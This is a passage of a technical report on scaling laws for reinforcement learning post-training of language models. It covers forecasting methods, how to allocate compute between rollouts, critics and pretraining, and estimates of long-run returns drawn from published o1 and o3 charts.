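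Instability seriously limits the method, because a sigmoid with A above R0 can only rise and so can't predict a collapse. At the standard batch size, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the length limit before finishing, and Khatri and colleagues recommend watching that percentage as a warning sign. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also fitted sigmoids well to most of its runs, but had to use the best observed score as the ceiling for unstable ones. The claim that stable recipes are predictable is therefore less helpful than it sounds, since a developer may have to run a recipe to learn that it is unstable.

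### Forecasting scores on other tasks

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. This makes the measurements clean, but developers usually care about other tasks, where performance can follow a different trend. In some of the smaller-batch runs, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the held-out pass rate kept improving. Interconnects points out that the study also used essentially one set of mathematics problems, most of which an 8-billion-parameter model could learn to solve from worked examples alone, and that it did not examine how to choose a base model.

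Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on those plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, when each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at update 200. The five benchmarks were MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in mathematics, LiveCodeBench in programming and ACPBench in planning.

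They compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear law:

R(C) = R0 + Blin × log(C/Cref)

Here Blin is the slope and Cref is the compute at which the fitted line equals the starting score. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. For the run with coding problems, the slope on AIME 2024 was 9.52 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 6.6 points per doubling. A percentage score can rise this way only for a while. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, before it flattened.

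Over a limited range, the two laws are almost impossible to tell apart. For example, a sigmoid with B equal to 1 rises from one third to two thirds of its total gain between half of Cmid and twice Cmid. Over that range, it never differs by more than 0.3% of the total gain from a line through the two endpoints that is straight in log compute. At eight times Cmid, however, the sigmoid has reached 89% of the gain, while the line has reached 100% and is still climbing. A good fit to the early data is therefore weak evidence of which law will hold later.

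Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both shapes appear. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training shifts probability towards strategies that work. They prove that both laws closely approximate the average score over a limited part of that shift. The proof assumes that there is a single training problem and that the model's ability to carry out strategies has stopped improving. It therefore explains why the curves are plausible, but doesn't show how far anyone can extrapolate them.

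Both laws fitted the first 200 updates well, but their predictions then diverged. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run with added coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid tracked it better on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, while the log-linear law increasingly overestimated the scores. A developer could not have reliably told from the first 200 updates which law to use for each run.

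Forecasts up to about twice the compute were reliable for the mathematics benchmarks and for the average of all five. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where individual scores moved around more. The fitted asymptotes show how weakly the data constrain the long-run result. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, measuring compute first in GPU-hours and then in updates:

| Training problems | Benchmark | Score at update 200 | Asymptote, using GPU-hours | Asymptote, using updates |
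| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid implies that a model scoring 35% on LiveCodeBench would eventually reach 100%, which is the highest value the fit allowed. The fitted midpoint lies beyond a million GPU-hours. For the other run, fitting the same scores with a different unit of compute moved the LiveCodeBench asymptote by more than ten points. On AIME 2024, one of the two asymptotes is below a score the model had already achieved. Cheng and colleagues caution that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

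This is consistent with ScaleRL's stable estimate of 0.645. Khatri and colleagues' run was already levelling off and was measured on 1,000 problems, whereas an AIME test has 30. A sigmoid fitted to a short run on a small benchmark may not give a trustworthy asymptote.

### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested forecasting methods on 682 runs that others had made public, including 150 reinforcement learning runs from more than twenty research and company repositories. Each method was given the first 20% of a run and had to predict the rest. The methods included standard curve fitting and 11 language models, which also had access to the run's settings, description and code excerpts.

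The skill score compares each forecast with the simplest baseline, which repeats the last observed value. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than this baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best curve fitter scored 0.62 and the best language model 0.66. On reinforcement learning runs, the best curve fitter scored 0.13 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43. Claude's score fell to 0.33 without the written information, so that information accounted for part of its lead.

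These results can't be compared directly with ScaleRL's. Zhao and colleagues did not test ScaleRL's sigmoid, and their forecasts covered a fivefold increase in training, while the forecast for ScaleRL's 100,000-hour run covered a twofold increase. Many of their curves also tracked reward on the current training problems, which is much noisier than a pass rate on 1,000 fixed problems. In one typical run, the early random swings were as large as the upward trend. But people training models ordinarily face these conditions, and curve fitting helped very little under them.

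Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasts help in choosing which runs to continue. On pretraining runs, choosing by forecast saved a third or more of the training budget compared with continuing the current leaders. On reinforcement learning runs, it worked no better than continuing the current leaders, so it did not reduce the early-leader problem.

Failing runs were also hard to spot. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. They did worse when it was 10% away. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of failures. A simple threshold on one measure of how far the model had drifted did better, but the researchers had also used that measure to help define many of the failures.

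### Elo scores in two games

The longest successful extrapolation comes from video games. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. They fitted their laws to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and tested them at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, up to 100 times the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

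Such experiments usually measure mean episode return, the average number of reward points an agent collects in a game, but this proved hard to forecast. A log-linear law fitted the return well in Starpilot but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller runs. A game's designers decide how many points each achievement is worth, so an agent can improve steadily for a long time with little change in its score and then gain many points from one new skill.

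Zheng and colleagues based their forecasts on Elo, the rating system used in chess, and fitted the return only for comparison. Because the games are single-player, they had every agent play the same 1,024 game instances and compared the agents in pairs. The agent with the higher return on an instance won it, and a tie counted as half a win for each. Winning by many points counted the same as winning by a few. They then converted the win rates into ratings and set a randomly acting agent's rating to zero.

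Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase added about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which means that the agent with more compute would win roughly 80% and 78% of contests against its predecessor. The predictions compare with the results as follows:

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starpilot | 10^18 FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 |
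| Craftax | 10^18 FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 |
| Craftax | 10^19 FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 |

At 10^19 FLOP, both predictions were about 80 points too high, equivalent to an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. From the fitted value at 10^17 FLOP, the agents improved by a little over four fifths of the predicted gain. That is impressive for a hundredfold increase in compute, though the shortfall in both games may be an early sign of flattening. It could also come from the choice of model size, since Zheng and colleagues tried only one size per game at that scale. The Craftax agent still set a record, with 54.0% of the maximum score compared with the previous best of 20.6%, though it used far more training data.

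Craftax also produced an exception to the smooth trend. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, fell behind at 3 × 10^14, and led again by 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents had learned to fight enemies, but stopped after discovering that entering the dungeon earned more reward. Because the new skill could reuse capacity from the old one, the larger network had no advantage, and the smaller one could play more games with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

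These results may not apply to language models, for several reasons. The game agents were small networks that started with no knowledge, while a reasoning model starts from extensive pretraining. The largest game run used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP. Zheng and colleagues tested only one algorithm, an older one called A2C. The games can also generate new levels indefinitely, whereas Khatri and colleagues had to train on the same mathematics problems repeatedly.

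Elo would be less helpful for problems with right or wrong answers. Two models that both solve nearly every problem would tie on almost all of them, so their ratings would be close together, as their pass rates are. Elo is also relative, so a developer could not tell from a forecast gain of 200 points how many problems the model would solve, which they would need to know to decide whether the extra training is worth its price.

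## Experiments on how to divide a compute budget

A forecast gives a developer some idea of what a larger compute budget would achieve, but the developer still has to decide how to divide it. A budget of 10,000 rollouts could cover 1,000 problems with ten attempts each, or 100 problems with 100 attempts each. The developer could also use the same GPUs to train a second network to judge the rollouts, or to pretrain a better base model. In 2026, four groups of researchers ran controlled experiments on choices like these.

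### More problems or more rollouts per problem

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the cost of training in rollouts:

C = P × n × M

P is the number of problems per update, n the number of rollouts per problem, and M the number of updates. A budget of one million rollouts with 32 problems per update allows about 3,900 updates at 8 rollouts per problem, but only 61 at 512.

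The experiments took about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. Most of them trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on one of two sets of mathematics problems. The model initially solved the 6,000 easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts, and the 5,000 hard ones in at most one of 16 attempts. For each value of n, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to the score on 300 held-out problems. They then looked up which n gave the highest score at each budget.

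Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly but levelled off early, while runs with many kept improving for longer. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. On easy problems, with 32 problems per update, the limit was 512, and 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems the limit was lower, and 512 gave a lower final score than smaller numbers did.

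Easy and hard problems follow the same trend for different reasons. If a model solves a problem 30% to 60% of the time, at least 94% of groups of eight rollouts will contain both successes and failures, and so provide a training signal. Extra rollouts mainly make that signal less noisy, and the model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tracked this with worst@4, the share of problems the model solves in all four attempts, and compared it with best@4, their name for pass@4. When the success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 80%, best@4 rises only from 94% to almost 100%, but worst@4 rises from 6% to 41%. On the easy set, the best n for worst@4 was larger than the best n for best@4.

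On hard problems, extra rollouts help the model find at least one success. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight has a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. On these problems, a large n mattered more for best@4, but it also wasted more compute on problems that remained out of reach. The researchers think this is why the best n levelled off sooner, since smaller groups allow more updates on problems where the model is already making progress.

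More rollouts may be impractical for the hardest problems. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, estimate that a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time may need 10,000 or more rollouts of it for a stable update. They first fine-tuned a model on several worked solutions per problem, and started reinforcement learning on a problem only once the model solved it at least 5% of the time. They tested this on a model with just 0.5 billion parameters.

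Another reason to prefer large groups is that an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared runs with 8 and 128 rollouts per problem at equal compute. Even some easy problems ended training with a success rate near zero, but the larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems. In a simplified setting with a single problem, theory would favour more updates rather than larger groups.

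The number of problems per update mattered less than n, the number of rollouts per problem. On the easy set, changing the number of problems moved the held-out score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing n. On the hard set, the two effects were much closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. If hardware fixes the total number of rollouts per update, the advice for easy problems is to include many problems in a short run and shift towards more rollouts per problem in a long one. There is no equally simple rule for hard problems, because the best division changed direction during training.

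The best values of n depend heavily on the setting. With only 500 training problems, the best n rose no higher than 256, and raising n to 512 led to overfitting. On problems that were easy for each model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct stopped improving or got worse at n = 128. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a best group size that does not depend on the total budget. In its test on a mathematics dataset, however, the best size was mostly 64 and rose to 128, the largest size tested, as the budget grew. The paper suggests that the finite supply of problems caused this shift. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also trained repeatedly on a fixed set, so it is unclear whether the trend would hold with a constant supply of new problems.

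Counting rollouts also misses a hardware effect, because each rollout takes less GPU time when a GPU processes many at once. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), larger batches with a retuned learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) cut the time GRPO needed to reach a target score by up to 29%. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports that tuning the learning rate for each configuration can change which problem-selection method looks better. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a square-root rule to scale it for the others.

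### Whether to train a critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate at every point how well a rollout is going, so it can work with a single rollout per problem. If the critic's estimate of success drops from 0.6 to 0.2 after a line of algebra, PPO can discourage that line in particular, which GRPO can't do.

The critic makes updates less noisy, but its estimates can be wrong. A setting in PPO controls how much updates rely on the critic's later estimates instead of the rollout's actual result. Relying more on those estimates reduces noise but increases systematic error. A larger batch averages out the noise but not the systematic error.

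Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, turned this into a formula for how closely an update points in the ideal direction:

similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/b)

Here b is the number of rollouts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 100, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000. With 100 rollouts per update, the similarity is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 1,500 rollouts. With 10,000, GRPO reaches 0.95 but PPO reaches only 0.80, because its similarity can't exceed its c.

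The team at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, carried out more than 1,200 training runs to test this account. Only 96 involved language models. In the others, very small networks learned to swing up a pendulum or move a simulated runner, tasks that needed so little compute that the researchers could measure the ideal direction directly.

The language-model runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks with up to 64 turns. Within each task, every run had the same number of updates, so larger batches used more compute. The table gives average test scores. With heavy reliance on the critic, the actual result has almost no direct weight at the start of a long rollout, compared with about 14% with lighter reliance.

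| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, lighter reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% |
| Command line | 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% |
| Command line | 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% |
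| Command line | 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes in both tasks. At large batch sizes, GRPO outperformed the version of PPO that relied heavily on the critic, but only matched the version that relied on it less.

On longer tasks, the critic remained an advantage at larger batch sizes. In the pendulum task, GRPO overtook PPO with heavy reliance on the critic at a batch of 4 when an attempt lasted 5 actions, at 256 when it lasted 25, and at 65,536 when it lasted 200. In the simulated runner task with 200 actions, PPO with lighter reliance on the critic was still ahead at 65,536, the largest batch tested. The command-line tasks fit this pattern, since GRPO needed a larger batch to catch up on them than in mathematics. But the command-line and mathematics experiments also differed in model, data and training setup, so task length may not be the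 only cause.

The critic is worth the extra compute if it saves enough rollouts. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored 33.8% using an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of preliminary critic training, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer making only one run would have to add those hours, but the total of about 141 would still be less than half of GRPO's.

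With 2,048 rollouts per update, the scores were practically equal and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. Given that difference, and if compute grows in proportion to rollouts, a critic offsets its extra compute only if it lets the developer cut rollouts by at least the same percentage. In the smaller runs, it allowed a cut of 75%.

The command-line results are less certain than the mathematics results. Wei and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their error bars reflect variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. They also gave the critic information hidden from the model, including the grading tests. In mathematics, a critic without such information did about as well, but they did not test this on the command-line tasks.

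### Model size, search, learning or feedback

A rollout from a 7-billion-parameter model takes nearly five times as much computation per token as one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a verifier can be a large model too. A budget counted in rollouts doesn't reflect these differences, so Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted FLOP instead and divided them into three parts: search (generating rollouts), learning (updating the model) and feedback (running the verifier).

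They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With the 3-billion-parameter model and rule-based rewards, the best runs spent about 72% of their FLOP on learning. With a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, the best runs spent 44% to 45%.

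Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that better feedback reduces the need for learning. The process reward model is a 7-billion-parameter network, and running it uses part of the fixed budget, so every other share shrinks.

The best division also depended on how the models were evaluated. The runs with the most updates usually had the highest final-answer accuracy on two benchmarks, but a middle setting scored highest when a model graded the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy differed little between reward systems. Their best scores ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, and sampling error alone is about two percentage points on a test of that size.

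The 72% is a poor guide to other training runs for two further reasons. First, each problem got only two rollouts. With a right-or-wrong reward, two rollouts receive different rewards at most half the time, even on a problem of ideal difficulty, so the model learns nothing from at least half of such groups. Cheng, Xie and colleagues used at least eight rollouts per problem in their main experiments. Second, FLOP shares differ greatly from shares of GPU time. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Learning would then account for 75% of the FLOP in an ordinary run with full weight updates and rule-based rewards, even though generation usually takes most of the GPU time.

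Wilhelm and Kao present the work as relevant to robot learning, because robots increasingly use language models for planning and feedback. However, they experimented only on mathematics problems, with one family of models and few repeated runs, and they do not claim a general law. They also tried using small pilot runs to choose the division. The pilot runs correctly indicated whether a setting favoured more or less learning, but this method did not improve the reward on held-out runs. Their most transferable suggestion is that developers report search, learning and feedback separately, since two runs with the same total compute can be very different.

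### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

All of these experiments took the base model as given. A developer who also controls pretraining can shift compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining, and so start reinforcement learning from a better model. Testing this with large language models would require many pretraining runs that each use a lot of compute, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess instead.

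Shen and colleagues pretrained small language models on human games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution. The main experiment had 36 runs, which combined four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of pretraining.

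From these runs they derived a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/Cref)

R is pass@1 after reinforcement learning (RL), C is the RL compute, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, Cref, set at 10^20 FLOP. It rises as the pretraining loss falls. The second term gives the change in score for every tenfold increase in RL compute, which is larger for models with more pretraining.

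To test the law, they left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was about 1.9 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for that model rose to 4.8 points, which suggests how quickly the predictions get worse for models larger than those used to fit the law.

Under the law, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. The best share also rose with budget in the measured runs, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. At small budgets, the pretrained model is too weak for reinforcement learning to achieve much. At larger budgets, additional pretraining brings smaller gains, and reinforcement learning becomes the better use of compute. The exact share matters less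 than the upward trend, because the predicted score changes little around the optimum.

These are shares of FLOP. If pretraining ran at 25% utilization and reinforcement learning at 10%, a 28% share for reinforcement learning would take about half of the GPU time. The shares also describe the training of a single model, so they are not directly comparable to the much larger post-training share in SemiAnalysis's chart of frontier labs.

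The advice changes if the developer cares about pass@16. For models larger than 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning barely improved pass@16 and sometimes made it slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute. An analysis of individual moves suggests why. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out a correct move that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

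The joint law can't hold at every scale, because a pass rate can't exceed 100% and the law has no upper limit. Suppose a model scores 40% at the reference compute and gains 10 points per tenfold increase. The law predicts 100% after a millionfold increase and 110% after another factor of ten. A smaller slope only delays the problem. With scores written as fractions and any positive slope g, the prediction passes 1 once compute exceeds

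C = Cref × 10^((1 − f(L))/g)

Shen and colleagues say their law is a local approximation to the sigmoid used for ScaleRL. The gain per tenfold increase in compute on a sigmoid is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the share of the total gain made so far, so it is largest at the halfway point. It falls to about a third of its maximum by 90% of the total gain, and to about 4% by 99%. A straight line fitted near the halfway point would still predict the maximum gain per tenfold increase at those later stages.

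The flattening was already visible in the chess data. On the easiest puzzles, the two largest models had nearly levelled off, and their fitted slopes were misleadingly low. The researchers could train the 20-million-parameter models for long enough to fit sigmoids, which gave ceilings between 12% and 47%. The law also limits the direct contribution of a lower pretraining loss, because loss can't fall below a certain floor, but it puts no such limit on the contribution of RL compute. Using the law far outside the tested range could therefore lead to allocating compute to reinforcement learning for gains that don't exist.

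An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics found the same two benefits of pretraining. It did not test how to divide the total budget, so the evidence for a rising RL share comes only from the chess experiments.

### Advice that depends on scale

| Choice | Effect of scale on the advice | Largest language model tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems or rollouts | More rollouts per problem at larger budgets, up to a plateau | 8 billion parameters |
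| Critic or no critic | A critic helps at small batches, and up to larger batches on longer tasks | 4 billion |
| Size, search, learning or feedback | No general trend established | 7 billion |
| Pretraining or reinforcement learning | A larger RL share at larger budgets | 680 million for the division, 1 billion for the mathematics check |

All four sets of experiments used small models by current standards. The chess experiments were the furthest from frontier scale, since their largest budgets were around 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a frontier budget of 10^26. The directions of the effects in the table are more believable than the exact numbers, because the best number of rollouts varied even between models of similar size.

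Bigger budgets allow bigger batches, which weaken the case for a critic, but the longer tasks that labs now train agents on strengthen it. Wei and colleagues' longest tasks had 64 turns, about a quarter of the 249 in a typical software engineering rollout at Microsoft AI. If the batch size GRPO needs to match training with a critic keeps rising with task length, a critic could still be worthwhile in very large runs, but nobody has published a comparison of the two at frontier scale.

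## Estimates of long-run returns from published charts

Frontier labs rarely publish learning curves for their reinforcement learning (RL), so outsiders have to estimate what more of it would achieve from a few charts that companies showed at product launches. Toby Ord did this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) and was pessimistic, estimating that a developer needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. In February 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a reply that accepted part of Ord's argument and disputed the rest.

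### Reading slopes from the o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its AIME score, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a hundredfold range of compute.

On the inference chart, the score rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the RL chart, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, or 15 points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

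Because the slope determines an exponent, small differences in reading the chart matter a great deal:

compute multiple = 10^(60 ÷ points gained per tenfold step)

| Points gained per tenfold step | RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 100,000 times |
| 15 (Ord's rounding) | 10,000 times |
| 16.5 (33% to 66%) | 4,300 times |
| 20 | 1,000 times |
| 30 (same as inference) | 100 times |

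The unrounded reading gives less than half of Ord's figure of 10,000, so that figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slopes come from a few points on axes without numbers. Ord partly answers the objection about the axes by pointing to a later version of the charts, which gives relative compute values and confirms the hundredfold range. The absolute amounts of compute remain unknown, as do the training details that could have affected the slope.

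The inference slope has more support. Ord finds about the same increase, from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Some other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

Some of the same gain may also appear on both charts. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. If o1's did too, part of the gain on the RL chart came from extra inference compute, and the return from training at a fixed answer length would be lower than 16.5 points per step.

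### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

A chart from the o3 launch covers a wider range of RL compute, with three tenfold steps for o1 and one more for o3, on a different version of AIME. The score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per step, which implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,400 times as much RL compute. This is the best support for Ord's estimate, because the chart spans the full 10,000-fold range and needs little extrapolation.

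Ord's second check uses token counts. If RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute to produce the same gain, then using ten times as much RL compute should improve performance as much as using √10, or about 3.2, times as many tokens. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matches o1's performance with roughly a third of the tokens. Judging by the pretraining losses reported earlier, the two base models predict text almost equally well, so a better base model probably doesn't explain the reduction in tokens.

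GPT-5 likewise matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on the software benchmark SWE-bench and the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Ord notes that this fits the pattern if OpenAI again increased RL compute tenfold. But OpenAI had not disclosed the increase, so the comparison can't confirm the exchange rate, which would be quite different if the increase were 3 times or 100 times.

Epoch AI accepts that these comparisons are broadly consistent with Ord's estimate. It mainly objects that the slope reflects the methods of the time. RL was a small part of the training cost of o1 and o3, so OpenAI had little reason to economize on it, and tasks and algorithms have probably improved since. Epoch AI cites the ScaleRL study as an example, where one recipe's slope was more than twice GRPO's, though at much lower compute. Doubling Ord's slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute would reduce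 the required increase in RL compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference.

Better algorithms also complicate Ord's checks, but in the opposite direction. If OpenAI improved its methods between o1 and o3, some of the threefold token saving came from those improvements, and the additional compute alone accounts for less than the full threefold saving.

### What another tenfold increase costs

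Even with poor returns, RL was a bargain at first because labs were using so little of it. If r is the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training cost after it |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
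| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10 units, where pretraining is 1 unit. When the two use equal compute, as in xAI's chart for Grok 4, the same increase raises the total from 2 units to 11.

On Ord's exchange rate, this spending gives a developer the same performance with a third of the tokens, which cuts the cost of serving the model by two thirds. At the 1% stage, the extra training pays for itself if serving would otherwise have cost more than about 13% of the original training bill. Once RL and pretraining are equal, serving would have to cost nearly seven times that bill.

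At the earlier conversion of about $225 million for 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold RL increase from equality would add about $1 billion and pay off if serving the model would otherwise cost more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic's serving costs for all its models in the first half of 2026 were below about $3 billion, a third of its compute bill. One such increase could therefore make sense for a heavily used model, but a second would add around $10 billion. This is close to Ord's forecast, which allows for "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ends.

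Ord also estimates how much RL compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times more training is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, gives 1,000,000 times more RL compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, that would mean replacing every GPU with five 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

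This step, which Ord calls an educated guess, is the weakest in the argument. It multiplies two uncertain exponents. If each tenfold increase in inference compute were worth 1.5 tenfold increases in RL compute instead of 2, the required increase in RL compute would be about 32,000-fold, still far out of reach for a lab that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining. The exact figure is uncertain, but with any exponent in this range, a lab using 2025 methods could not get a GPT-sized jump from RL compute alone.

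### How much information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord also proposes a reason why RL might be inefficient. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes at most 16 or 17 bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord puts the real figure at perhaps 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

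In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback, and then receives one bit at most. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a near-certain failure carries almost no information.

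One update in ScaleRL's standard setup uses 768 rollouts of up to 14,336 tokens each. At full length, these rollouts contain about 11 million tokens and provide at most 768 bits of information. Pretraining on the same number of tokens, at 3 bits each, would provide about 33 million bits, or 43,000 times as many. Agents get even less information per token. Ord guesses that a task near the limit of o3's abilities might take a million output tokens to yield a single bit.

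These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit from one source may be far more useful than a bit from another. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million right-or-wrong rewards, which carry at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would have offered about 44 trillion bits. DeepSeek still raised the model's AIME score by more than 60 points with those rewards, a gain that counting bits would not have predicted.

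The likely explanation is that the reward only had to make the model do often what the base model could already do occasionally. Selecting among existing behaviors takes little information, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one option among a million. Many bits in pretraining, by contrast, go to details like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord gives this example when conceding that the argument may "carry a lot less weight" than it seems to.

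Also, RL's low information rate can explain a shallow slope only if the rate keeps falling during training. If RL always delivered a thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, a developer would need a thousand times more compute to reach any given score. On a logarithmic chart, this would move the whole line to the right without making it less steep.

Longer rollouts could cause such a fall. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more updates. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, the longer rollouts halve the slope. They may therefore account for part of what Ord sees in the o1 chart, and limiting their length might recover some of the loss.

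Richer rewards, such as partial credit, are another possible remedy, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits of information from a finely graded score.

Oxford AIGI's essay ends with the hypothesis that RL may teach a narrow skill very well while improving untrained skills much less than pretraining did. Google DeepMind's early game-playing agents were far better than humans at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. If the same holds for language models, labs have to pay for environments for each skill they want to add. Their heavy spending on environments fits this hypothesis, but would also make sense if the environments sold well as products.

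### Evidence since GPT-5

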